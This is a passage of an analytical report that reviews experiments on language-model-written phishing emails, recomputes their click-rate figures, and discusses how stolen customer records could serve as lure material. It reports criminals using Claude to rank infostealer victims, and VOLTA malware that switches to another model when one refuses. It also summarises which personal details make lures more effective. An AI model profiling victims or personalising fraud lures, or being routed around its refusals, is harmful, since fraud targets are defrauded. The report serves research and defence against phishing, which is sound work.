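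Czybik and colleagues tested whether more information makes a better lure. They divided the people they had information on into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the model wrote, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). People with the longest profiles clicked on personalised emails only half as often as the others, contrary to what one would expect.

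| | Short profile (up to 476 tokens) | Medium (477 to 656) | Long (over 656) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a personalised email | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Clicked on a generic email (both versions combined) | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Word overlap between source text and profile (60th percentile) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of the profile's words that reappear in the email (median) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
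| Emails with almost no main words in common with the profile | 65% | 62% | 70% |

The researchers attribute the drop to how the model handles large amounts of text. When given only a few facts, it repeats them in a short, specific email, but when given many, it paraphrases, leaves things out and wanders off the subject, so the email feels less personal. Their evidence is in the last three rows of the table.

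*Word overlap* compares how often each word occurs in the extracted web text and in the profile, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell steadily as profiles got longer, which means the model was rewording more and possibly inventing more. But although overlap dropped by 30% between the short and medium profiles, people in those two groups clicked about equally often.

The figures on *retention*, the share of a profile's words that reappear in the email, are weaker evidence. The difference between 0.18 and 0.17 is tiny, and the measure penalises long profiles. An email that reuses 18% of a 400-token profile contains 72 of its tokens, while one that reuses 17% of an 800-token profile contains 136. Emails based on long profiles may well have included more personal detail in total.

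*Topical drift* has a similar problem. The researchers compared the 15 most frequent words in each profile with the 15 most frequent in the email. In the table's last row, "almost no main words in common" means they shared at most two. That was true of 70% of emails written from long profiles and 65% of those written from short profiles, even though the emails from short profiles did twice as well.

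Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence are more careful, perhaps because they are senior academics who get a lot of unwanted email. In two earlier campaigns at the same university, academic staff clicked 5.3% of the time and other staff 7.0%, although the two groups received different messages. If caution were the whole explanation, people with long profiles should also have clicked less on the generic emails, but they clicked on those as often as people with short profiles did. Each group produced only ten to twelve clicks on the generic emails, so there could still be a moderate difference in caution.

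A narrower version of this explanation fits both results better. The personalised emails were mostly conference invitations, collaboration requests and seminar announcements, whereas the generic ones were a password notice and a staff survey. Prominent academics often receive dubious conference invitations and may have learned to ignore them without getting any better at spotting a fake password notice. The study did not test this. It also measured how much the model wrote about a person, which is only a rough guide to how much the web contains about them. Some profiles may be long because the model mixed two people together.

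### From public pages to stolen records

Both studies used public web pages about people at universities, who are much easier to find online than most, rather than stolen data. Czybik's software still found nothing public for 3,731 of the university's 7,741 employees, or 48%, and could send them only generic emails. The share would probably be a good deal higher among customers of an energy supplier, since few people have a web page that lists their email address. A stolen customer file covers all of these customers, including people like Ellen, whom a search of the open web would mostly miss.

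The file also removes the hardest part of the work, because each row already links a name to an email address. Czybik's team spent about three cents per person, and skipping the search and page-reading would have saved them about 1.3 cents of that. Some wholesale records cost less than 1.3 cents, so a criminal could save money by buying them even if they persuaded no extra people to click.

A supplier's file also contains contract dates and payments that Ellen would expect only her supplier to know, whereas a staff page shows a person's job and interests, which any stranger could look up. The supplier is an obvious sender to impersonate, while the university experiment relied on guesses about which of its fictitious senders each person would find plausible. A customer row is usually short, so the model has little room to stray from the facts.

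Stolen records can also be outdated or wrong. If Ellen has switched suppliers, a message about her old tariff could be less effective than a vague one. A model given only one bad row, like those with Hunt's email address, has nothing to check it against.

Combining several breaches can fill the gaps, but it brings back the problem of identifying the right person. Two files might both contain an Ellen Marsh, with different addresses because she moved or because they are different women. Heiding's tool misidentified some people even though it had each person's university and field. The Telegram bot that Bergeron found partly avoids this problem by matching on email address, but families sometimes share one, and people often give a false name or date of birth when they register for a website.

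### Criminals who sort stolen data with models

Criminals are already using models to read stolen data, mostly to decide which victims to focus on. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, described a member of a Russian-speaking criminal forum who had connected Claude to infostealer logs. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories such as social media and games, counted the visits, and produced a ranked list of the victim's interests and a behavioural profile. The forum member was showing the method to other criminals, and Anthropic reports no resulting fraud.

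A more developed example, the infostealer VOLTA, appeared in October 2026. It takes passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, then uses language models to profile the victim and rank the most valuable assets, according to *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Cisco Talos. *Infostealer VOLTA lässt Claude Beute bewerten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how VOLTA also searches the victim's open Gmail session for order confirmations that verify the home address, and adds the person's employer and order history. The software then sends everything to a Claude model for an estimate of what the victim is worth and how best to exploit them. The criminal who bought the software gets the result on Telegram.

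Profiles like this avoid most of the faults of a leaked database. The facts come from the victim's own accounts on the day of the theft, and the malware checks the address against real deliveries. But the profiles cover only people whose computers the malware has infected, a much smaller group than everyone in a company's customer file.

According to *The VOLTA infostealer*, an episode of Cisco Talos's podcast Talos Takes, this sorting used to be the bottleneck, because stealing data in bulk was easy but working out which victims were worth the effort was slow and tedious. VOLTA can also call on several models, so if one refuses a request, it can use another. It may not be the only such product. *Даркнет внедряет умный HR* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes $300 software that finds the most valuable victims within seconds.

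A model can identify a victim's bank, crypto wallet and shopping habits from an infostealer log, which Herley's targeted attacker could not do. This exposes people whose wealth was not visible before. The information helps criminals who choose their victims, as a private bank's customer list would, but it does not make writing to everyone more worthwhile. Extortionists sort stolen data for a similar purpose. Anthropic (2025) investigated one who had Claude read stolen financial records to decide how large a ransom to demand.

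Other criminals use a model to write software that does the sorting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who, working alone, used Claude to build a search engine for stolen records. The search engine put identity and phone numbers from different breaches into a common format, cross-referenced them with data the activist had stolen himself, and let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers. In a separate case, a seller of stolen payment cards ran a searchable collection of French breach data. One part of it covered about 400,000 telecoms customers and included bank account numbers.

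The activist's approach is far cheaper per person than having a model read every record. At Czybik's two cents per profile, profiling ten million people would cost about $200,000. A program that a model writes once can match and rank the same ten million rows for very little, and the criminal then needs to pay for a model to read only the rows that look promising.

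## Measuring what personal details add to a lure

Czybik and colleagues nearly tripled the click rate by sending people emails that a model had personalised. That overall result does not show which facts in a profile raised the rate, or whether facts from a stolen file would work as well as facts from a staff page. A criminal with Ellen's row has to decide which of its facts to put in the message. Researchers have tested the effect of such details since 2005, long before language models could write the emails.

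### Three jobs for a personal detail

A personal detail can make the sender look genuine, because the target assumes that only the real company would know it. It can also make the message relevant to something the target has or expects. Finally, it can exploit a relationship, by making the message mention or appear to come from someone the target knows.

Ellen's date of birth, home address and last payment could convince her that the sender is genuine. Her account with the supplier and the date her tariff ends make the subject relevant to her. An order history can do both, since a shopper waiting for a parcel will want to read about it and may not expect a stranger to know what is inside. Almost nothing in Ellen's row helps a criminal pose as someone she knows. To do that, he needs an address book, a mailbox, or something like the private messages that thieves took from Canvas.

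Krebs on Security (2018), a cybercrime news site, describes a fraudster who used personal data to try to prove that he was calling from Wells Fargo's fraud department. He phoned a man named Sasser and asked for his current PIN. When Sasser wondered why a bank would need to ask, the caller correctly recited the last four digits of Sasser's Social Security number. The call still seemed wrong to Sasser. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the tactic works.

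### Messages from a friend

The largest measured effect comes from impersonating someone the target knows. For *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) used friendships that Indiana University students had made public on social networking sites. They sent 487 students an email that appeared to come from a friend, and 94 others the same email from an invented person with a university address. The link led to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university password. Of the students who got the email from a supposed friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of the others. Herley used these figures for targeted and generic phishing.

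Both groups got the same message, so the friend's name is the most likely reason for the difference. The researchers suspect that the stranger's university address raised the 16% figure by making that email more believable, in which case the gain over ordinary spam would be larger. But they emailed people aged 18 to 24 who had revealed a lot about themselves online, and email systems now check senders' addresses much more strictly than in 2005. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to how Ellen would react.

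A programming error also produced a test of wrong details. The team meant to send 260 students a message forwarded by a friend, but each received an email addressed to somebody else that seemed to come from the recipient's own account. Even so, 53% entered their password. These students had unusually many friends online, so they were not directly comparable with the other groups, but the result suggests that a lure can work despite an obvious mistake.

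### Names and usernames as proof

*Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) studied an auction site that told its users a message containing their registered name was genuine. The researchers matched about 280 usernames to email addresses and sent those people what looked like questions from other users, which they could answer only by logging in. The reply rate was 15% when the message included the person's name and username and 19% when it left them out.

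Given the margins of error, the effect of including the name could be anywhere from lowering the response by about ten points to raising it by about two. The question also changed from round to round, which could have hidden a small effect. Both of these messages contained a genuine link. The researchers tested suspicious-looking links only in messages that included the name, so the experiment does not show whether a name makes people more likely to respond to an email that otherwise looks fake.

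Two German experiments in which a stranger sent students a link to party photos provide some evidence that greeting people by first name makes them more likely to click. In *Susceptibility to URL-based Internet Attacks* (Benenson, Hintz and Girard, 2014), 56% of the 158 people who got the link by email clicked. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* (Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth, 2017), only 20% of 975 did. The earlier emails greeted people by first name and the later ones just began with "Hey!", which the researchers think is the main reason for the drop.

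That is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in other ways too. The first email mentioned a party the previous week, while the second mentioned New Year's Eve, when people may remember better where they were. Of the 502 people in the second experiment who explained why they had not clicked, only 25 said that the message was anonymous or did not address them by name.

Burda, Chotza and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Tailored Phishing Techniques in Industry and Academia*, included a first name in an experiment on 747 staff at a university and a consultancy. Everyone got an email that seemed to come from their employer and asked them to log in and register their holiday plans. One version was plain, four added a standard persuasion device such as a deadline or an appeal to authority, and four more changed how the email delivered that device. The devices added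 little to an email that already suited the workplace, but changing how they were delivered could raise success up to threefold.

This does not mean that a name triples success. Only one of the four delivery methods used a fact about the recipient, their first name. The others added the sender's contact details or changed the subject line. The samples were also small, with about 40 people per version in each organisation. If eight out of 40 people enter a password, the true rate could be between about 10% and 35%.

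Burda (2024), in *Let the weakest link fail, but gracefully*, reviewed 169 studies of this kind of deception and found that many tailored lures did much better than generic ones, but that greeting people by name made no difference in some experiments.

### Posing as the right organisation

An experiment with phone calls comes closest to showing how much a leaked customer list helps a scammer. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues had a machine call 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University in 2017 and play recorded messages. Some messages claimed to be from the US tax office and others from the university's payroll administration, and all of them asked for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number. The researchers counted people as possibly tricked if they typed in digits and did not say afterwards that the call had failed to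 convince them. By that measure, the tax office calls possibly tricked 3 of 600 people and the university calls 39 of 600.

Some of that 13-fold difference may come from the phone numbers, since the tax office calls showed a Washington area code and the university calls a local one. When the team made tax office calls with a local code, they tricked 6 people out of 300. A university message about withheld pay still tricked three and a half times as many, 21 out of 300. The paper's summary credits faked caller ID, but displaying a plausible caller name only raised the number tricked from 21 to 31, which could easily be due to chance.

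The university calls used only one fact about each person, where they worked. A leaked customer list gives a criminal a similar fact about everyone on it. But most people probably worry more about their pay than about their energy supplier, so the effect on Ellen would probably be smaller.

People's explanations in the 2017 party-photo experiment also show how much relevance matters. Among 117 people who clicked and explained why, 27% said the message fitted their New Year's Eve. Among those who did not click, 39% said it did not fit. The sender did not know who had been to a party, so the same text worked on some people and put others off. A criminal with a customer file can use its details to write a message that fits each recipient.

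### Rating emails that people know are fake

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) added personal details to phishing emails in layers. They asked 180 working adults in the US for facts about their jobs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each level of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100, then chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

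| Level | Facts the model received | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the fourth level clearly increased the share of people who said they would open the link. It also had the clearest gain in rating, nearly eight points over the first level, while the third level's four-point gain was borderline.

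Coworkers' names appeared only at level 4. In 300 of the 358 emails at that level, a named person mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47% of those emails. The figures imply that they would have opened it in only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is lower than at level 1, even though the model had the same facts for all 358. The numbers are small and the model chose the form of each email, but the results suggest that the appeal to a coworker relationship mattered more than the amount of detail.

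Additional details also gave people more reasons for suspicion. In participants' written explanations, a third of the comments about how well an email fitted their work were negative. One email asked someone to bring lesson plans, but their job did not involve any. People were also suspicious of email requests that they would have expected on Microsoft Teams or by phone. A criminal with an old leaked file would probably make more such mistakes, because these participants had supplied the facts themselves shortly before reading the emails.

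The 43% is not a click rate. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe a test in which people correctly identified 83% of phishing emails but only 52% of genuine ones, and attribute this to the participants knowing they were being tested.

Other features of the survey could have pushed the figure up. Participants had to read every email and could not choose to ignore it, and opening the link carried no risk. By contrast, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university staff and found that, where the software tracked it, recipients opened only 35% of the emails.

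Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger, so the survey's answers can't be converted into a real click rate. The differences between levels are more trustworthy because participants judged all the emails under the same conditions. But those differences may also be off if expecting phishing affects people's judgement of personalised emails more or less than their judgement of plain ones.

### Judging a phishing experiment

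A good experiment assigns people to lures at random, because some people click much more than others. Among the staff that Hydari and colleagues studied, 20% of those who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, so a lure can look more effective than it is if more habitual clickers receive it. Both party-photo experiments used separately recruited groups for email and Facebook. Email got more clicks in the first (56% against 38%) and Facebook got more in the second (42.5% against 20%), so neither result is strong evidence of which channel is more dangerous.

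The generic lure should match the personalised one in everything except the detail being tested. The emails at Indiana University did, but the question also differed in those at the auction site. Burda and colleagues used a holiday email already tailored to the workplace as their baseline, so their results show what a technique adds to a tailored lure rather than to spam. The word "targeted" in a paper is also unreliable, because Burda found experiments that claimed to target their recipients but used messages that could have gone to anybody.

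Recipients should not know about the test, which is hard to ensure. Less than five hours after the calls began at Arizona State, the journalism school emailed its staff a warning. To limit gossip, Burda's team sampled only 30% of employees in each job category. Earlier training also affects the results. In that experiment, the consultancy regularly sent its staff test emails, while the university gave no phishing training.

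Clicking a link and entering data are different outcomes, and Burda criticises researchers who treat every click as a successful attack. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed, 12.5% of recipients clicked, but where the software recorded password entry, the rate was 3.0%. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, does better by separately counting clicks, dangerous actions such as entering a password, and reports of suspicious emails.

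The difference matters for the conversion rate in the profit formula. According to Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, more than 80% of the Indiana University students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend followed the link, so nearly nine in ten of those who clicked also entered a password. If the campaigns that recorded passwords in Hydari's data were typical of the rest, only about one in four people who clicked in that data entered a password. Impersonating a friend may therefore increase both the click rate and the share of clickers who enter a password. This makes it less likely that personalised lures mainly attract extra people who back out later, although people give up a password more easily than money.

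### Which leaked details have evidence behind them

| Detail in a breached file | Job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Account with a named firm | Relevance | Measured for employers: 7% tricked, against 2% for the tax office (Tu and colleagues) |
| Friends, colleagues or private messages | Relationship | Measured: 72% entered a password, against 16% (Jagatic and colleagues) |
| Name or username | Proof | Measured, with no clear gain (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz) |
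| Order history, tariff or contract date | Relevance and proof | Assumed; job responsibilities, a similar kind of detail, did not increase intention to click (Francia and colleagues) |
| Home address, date of birth or identity number | Proof | Assumed; anecdotes such as Sasser's call |

Customer files rarely contain the kind of data that has the strongest effect. A criminal can also impersonate Ellen's supplier and send everyone on its list the same message without a language model. A model adds value only if a message that mentions Ellen's own tariff works better than the generic message.

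None of these experiments measured the effect of adding tariff or order details to a message that appears to come from a company the recipient uses. The auction-site experiment came closest, and it found no gain from adding a name and username. Researchers who compare a personalised email posing as Ellen's supplier with a generic email posing as a company she has never used will credit the model with an effect that may come mostly from the customer list.

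## Reading the experiments on model-written phishing

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* describes the best-known early demonstration. Hazell collected the Wikipedia pages of British MPs elected in 2019, had GPT-3.5 condense each page into a biography, and then had OpenAI's models write personal messages to more than 600 members. He sent none of them and judged them by reading them. GPT-3's messages were generic enough to send to almost any MP, while GPT-4's mentioned the member's earlier career and family background. Hazell found the messages realistic enough to worry about, though parts were exaggerated or contrived.

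His exercise showed that a model could write hundreds of different, fluent messages from public facts, but it could not show whether anyone would believe them. MPs are also unusual targets, because each has a long public biography and hears from strangers every day.

For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, researchers asked people to rate 35 model-written emails based on social media posts. Other people rated real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects them. The model's emails scored highly on personalisation and aroused less suspicion than the real ones. Emails that seemed more personal tended to arouse less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. But the people whose posts the emails drew on never received them, so they had no chance to notice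 a wrong detail about themselves. The ratings can be used to rank the emails, but the profit formula uses a click rate, which can be measured only by sending them.

### The trials that sent their emails

Several of the largest trials tested whether a model can write a good email to send to everyone, rather than whether it can personalise one. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a university, with emails that seemed to come from inside the recipient's organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, who reviewed this research, the model's emails could match those that people wrote. They also describe a study in which Weinz and colleagues (2025) sent model-written emails to staff at organisations of different sizes and got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Sniegowski's 2025 master's thesis at Marquette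 University, with 23,743 recipients, also used the same text for everybody.

Other researchers gave the model facts about its targets. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) used little more than a first name and a university in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, and Heiding and colleagues later repeated the experiment with researched profiles of the targets. For *Artificial Scams* (2026), a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni built software that starts from an email address and looks for the owner's social media accounts. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services company.

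| Trial | Recipients | Facts about each person | Click rate, model-written | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 volunteers at a US university | Name and university | 30–44%; 43–81% with human guidance | 19–28% for an old phishing email; 69–79% for one the researchers wrote |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 people at a university | None | About the same as the comparison | Human-written emails |
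| Weinz and colleagues | 36,699 employees of three organisations | None | Above 30% in places | Ordinary phishing, which did worse in some cases |
| Utrecht thesis | Staff of one company | Job and demographic data | Higher than the comparison | Generic emails from earlier campaigns |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 volunteers from universities | Public web pages | 54%; 56% with human help | 12% for adapted spam; 54% for one expert-written email |
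| Maroni | 56 engineering students | Social media | 29% | 4% for a generic email |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | Public web pages | 10.0% | 3.7% and 4.1% for generic emails; 24.2% for handwritten personal ones |

Click rates for model-written emails range from 10% to 81%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who the recipients were, what they expected, and which people the researchers counted.

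### Volunteers who had signed up for emails

Heiding's team recruited people for both trials with flyers and university mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. In 2023 everyone got an offer of a Starbucks gift card. GPT-4 wrote the email for one group. The researchers wrote another group's email themselves using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive emails credible and relevant. A third group got an email that combined the two methods, and the control group got an old phishing email on the same theme. Counting all the volunteers, the researchers' own email had the highest click rate, at 69%. GPT-4's email had a click rate of 30%, compared with 19% for the control, a difference of three clicks in groups of about 28 people.

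The 2023 results are ranges because 35 of the 112 volunteers never answered a follow-up message, and the team calculated the rates with and without inactive people. Anyone who had clicked counted as active, so leaving out inactive people could only raise the rates. The rate for the combined version rose from 43% to 81%, just above the 79% for the researchers' own email. The lower numbers are better for estimating fraud, since criminals also write to people who rarely read their email. Even these may be too high, because the team sent the email again to anyone who had not clicked after three days, and the volunteers were getting an Amazon gift card for taking part, so they had reason to expect one.

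The team ran its later trial in 2024, randomly assigning 101 volunteers to four groups, and published the journal version in 2026. For one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each person a different email using a profile the software had compiled from the web. For another, the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending. In the fully automated group, 14 of 26 people clicked, compared with 14 of 25 in the group with human help, 13 of 24 who received the expert-written email, and 3 of 26 in the control group.

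With groups this small, the true click rate could be from about 36% to 71% for the automated emails and from 4% to 29% for the control. The automated emails got 4.7 times as many clicks as the control, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 14. The trial is good evidence that the personalised emails worked better than the control email, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

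The control email was also weak. The researchers adapted it from real spam, an invitation to a research workshop that asked for payment, and reworded it until email programs stopped blocking it. The personalised emails could offer each person something that suited their work. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of personal facts with those of a more attractive offer and better writing.

### One email that suits everyone

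The human experts in the 2024 trial wrote a single email about a research project broad enough to interest people in any field, added each recipient's name, and sent it to all 24 people in the group without researching any of them. The claim that the model "matched human experts" means that its 26 individually written emails did as well as one email that suited the whole audience.

Personalisation shows no uplift when the expert email is the generic lure, since the personalised and expert emails both had a 54% click rate. However, in 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link mistakenly covered another 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. If the mistake increased clicks, the intended version's rate was nearer 38%, and personalisation raised it by a factor of 1.4. With so few people, the researchers consider it just as possible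 that the difference between the two groups was chance.

They also doubt that such an email would work on a larger and more varied audience. That seems right for a list of random people, but less so for a list of one energy supplier's customers, who all have a contract with the same company.

In the Utrecht trial, too, emails that the model fitted to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails fitted to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may arouse suspicion. It also reports no significant difference between GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The trial is valuable because, unlike those by Heiding's and Czybik's teams, it measured a step beyond the click. Its comparison with generic emails is weaker because those came from earlier campaigns, which may have differed in staff, season and subject.

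Maroni's results suggest that phishing emails work better when they use facts about the individual. Eight of the 28 people sent a personalised email clicked on it, compared with one of the 27 sent a generic email. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups also differed in other ways. The first group were students, mostly from computing courses, who had filled in a form and agreed to the use of their personal data. The university's IT department supplied the second group from a list of engineering students, and they got their email about three weeks later. Maroni thinks signing up made the first group more cautious, but it could equally have made them more willing to open an unfamiliar message.

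Relevance to the person seems to matter. Within the personalised group, 7 of the 14 people whose email covered one of their real interests clicked, compared with 1 of the other 14. None of the five people whose email had the wrong name clicked, but that would happen about one time in six even if names made no difference. Two people wrote back to point out a mistake, one about the name and one about a supposed interest.

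### 7,741 warned employees

The trial by Czybik and colleagues is the most informative of these because it was large and compared model-written, handwritten and generic emails. They built it into the compulsory phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and sent each employee one email.

The team picked 100 of the 4,010 people with public information at random, and a senior researcher wrote their emails by hand, using the same kind of web information and the same fictitious senders as the models. The team had also formed three groups by length of profile, and it randomly chose 200 people from each to receive a generic email. The models wrote personalized emails for the remaining 3,310 people. The 3,731 employees without public information also got generic emails.

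The two generic emails were the password notice, modelled on the university's earlier training, and the invitation to a staff survey, written by GPT-4o. An open-weight model wrote the personalised emails. The researchers gave it extra training on invented examples, and chose it after ten colleagues rated the candidates without knowing which model was which. They wanted to know what a criminal of moderate means could do without much tuning, so they regard the result as a lower limit.

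A week before the emails started, the staff received a message announcing the training. It linked to material on spotting phishing and told them to delete suspicious emails and not click, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. It did not give the exact timing of the emails, which went out over two weeks.

Of the people who got a model-written personal email, 330 clicked, which the paper reports as 10.0%. The click rate was 3.7% for the survey invitation and 4.1% for the password notice. The handwritten personal emails had the highest rate, 24.2%, with 24 clicks from 99 people. The researchers concluded that personalisation with models almost triples the click rate (2.74 times).

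### Checking the 2.74

The ratio of 2.74 is based on 354 clicks on 3,276 personalized emails and 144 clicks on 3,653 generic ones. The 354 clicks include 24 on handwritten emails, so the ratio does not reflect model-written emails alone. The model's 10.0% click rate is a share of all emails sent, while the generic rates are shares of emails delivered. Counting only delivered emails, the model's rate is 10.4%, or 2.6 times the rate for all generic emails combined.

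These are small corrections. The larger problem is that the headline number compares two kinds of people as well as two kinds of email, because 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without public information, who could not have received a personal one. They clicked on generic emails 3.6% of the time, while people with public information clicked on the same two emails 5.9% of the time. Part of this difference may come from accounts that nobody reads. About 17% of the emails to people without public information failed to arrive, compared with 9% for the others, and an abandoned account can also accept an email that no one opens.

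The 600 people the team set aside allow a fair comparison because those with public information were randomly assigned a personal or a generic email. The counts are in the paper's appendix.

| Comparison (delivered emails) | Personal | Generic | Difference in points | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: all personal emails, including handwritten, against all generic | 10.8% | 3.9% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
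| Model-written against all generic | 10.4% | 3.9% | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| People with public information: model-written against both generic emails | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5) |
| The same people: against the model-written survey invitation | 10.4% | 6.8% | 3.6 | 1.5 (0.96 to 2.4) |
| The same people: against the handwritten password notice | 10.4% | 4.9% | 5.4 | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.5) |

In a like-for-like comparison, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of between 1.5 and 2. The paper's summary gives the attacker's gain for users with public information as 2.74, but the figure for those users is 1.8.

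The intervals are wide because the comparison groups are small. About 100 people in each profile group were sent each generic email, and between 83 and 98 received it. Seven of the 92 people with short profiles clicked on the survey invitation (7.6%), but the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The data cannot quite rule out that personalisation added nothing compared with the survey invitation alone, but they can when the two generic emails are combined.

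There is a case for either end of the range. A criminal with a model can also use it to write a good generic email, which favors the survey invitation as the more realistic comparison and 1.5 as the better estimate. The staff had also seen emails like the password notice in training, which probably lowered its click rate and made the personal emails look more effective. But the survey invitation got only 18 clicks from these people to the password notice's 14, a difference that could easily be luck, so pooling the two emails is safer.

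Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate among people with short and medium profiles. A row in a customer file is more like a short profile than a long one, so an analyst might favour the upper part of the range for stolen records. That assumes the model would use tariffs and payment dates as it used job titles, which this trial did not test.

Even in the fair comparison, the personal and generic emails were about different subjects, so recounting the results cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the personal facts. Sending the same staff a generic conference invitation would have shown how much each contributed to the gain.

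### What a warning and a spam filter do to the ratio

The researchers expect people who have had no warning to click more and to be more affected by personalisation. The first expectation is plausible, and they cite an earlier experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people without a warning clicked more. The second doesn't follow. Training teaches people to recognise familiar, generic phishing, and the researchers suggest that the staff had got better at it. If so, the warning may have reduced clicks on the generic emails more than clicks on the personal ones. The ratio of the personal click rate to the generic one would then be lower than 1.8 among untrained people, even though both rates would be higher.

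Spam filters, by contrast, probably make a personal lure's advantage over ordinary spam larger than these trials suggest, if it is counted per email *sent*. The university's filter let all the trial's emails through by arrangement, so the click rates only measure what happens once an email is in the inbox. When the team exposed 3,949 of its emails to the filter and the university's other defences, they flagged one. Real bulk phishing is easier to block, because a filter that has seen a text once can stop thousands of copies. Heiding's team had to drop or reword several control emails that email providers blocked, while none of the model-written ones were blocked. But a model can avoid sending identical copies by varying the text, without knowing anything about the recipient.

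The handwritten emails got 4.1 times the generic rate among comparable people. There is little reason to treat their 24.2% rate as an upper limit on what better models could achieve, as Czybik's team does. One person wrote those emails in two minutes each after five minutes of reading, and the true rate could lie anywhere between 17% and 34%. A like-for-like factor of 1.5 to 2 is best understood as the result for cheap local models of early 2025, and a criminal using a current model may well do better.

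### How 54% and 10% can both be right

The rate in Heiding's later trial is more than five times the rate in Czybik's, although in both studies a model researched people at universities and wrote to each of them. The most obvious difference is that Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive emails, while Czybik's recipients had just read an instruction to delete suspicious messages. Heiding's volunteers had also told the team their field of work and then received a message about something in that field.

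The other click rates in the two trials support this explanation. Heiding's control email got 12%, about three times the rate of Czybik's generic ones. Human-written emails got 54% in one trial and 24% in the other. If the writer were the main cause of the gap, those two rates should have been closer. The share of emails that people open also limits the click rate. In the university phishing tests that Hydari and colleagues analysed, recipients opened only 35% of the emails, so the click rate could not have reached 54%.

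The quality of the model probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Heiding's team used two leading commercial models of 2024. GPT-4o searched the web repeatedly until it had enough material for a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. Czybik's models worked from five search results. The trials cannot separate the effect of the model from differences in audience, or from chance in a group of 26.

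Neither number is a reliable click rate for ordinary customers, because the 10% comes from people on their guard and the 54% from people waiting for an email. The uplift applies a little better to other settings, because anything that changes everyone's willingness to click affects both emails being compared. But it still depends on the email used for comparison. In the same experiment, Heiding's automated emails did 4.7 times as well as adapted spam but no better than an email that suited the group.

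### How a trial with 101 people became an industry figure

Early coverage described the 54% accurately. *Researchers: AI makes phishing more effective*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reported that a group mainly from Harvard had tested the emails on 101 participants. It gave the gain over untargeted phishing as 3.5-fold, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, or 3.5 times *more* than 12%. The article seems to have confused the two.

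Companies then repeated the figure in industry reports, as Microsoft did in 2025, and it later returned to the academic literature without a citation to the original trial. *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, opens with evidence that criminals are adopting AI. It cites industry reports for the finding that "AI-enabled phishing operations" had click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both numbers match those in Heiding's trial, which is almost certainly their source.

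The new wording changes the meaning. "Operations" and "campaigns" suggest that somebody measured criminals' emails to ordinary victims, but the 54% is 14 clicks from 26 volunteers and the 12% is three clicks from another 26. "Up to" suggests the best of many results. Without a caveat, a reader could multiply 54% by the number of phishing emails in circulation and get an enormous number of victims.

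The newer result is also starting to be reported inconsistently. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an August 2026 announcement from the Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, describes personalised emails as three times as effective as generic ones in its subtitle and 2.4 times as effective in its text. The 2.4 matches the model's 10.0% divided by the password notice's 4.1%, but the paper uses that number for how much better the handwritten emails did than the model's. The announcement doesn't mention that the generic emails went mostly to different people from the personalised ones.

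## Extending the estimate to phone calls, long conversations and extortion

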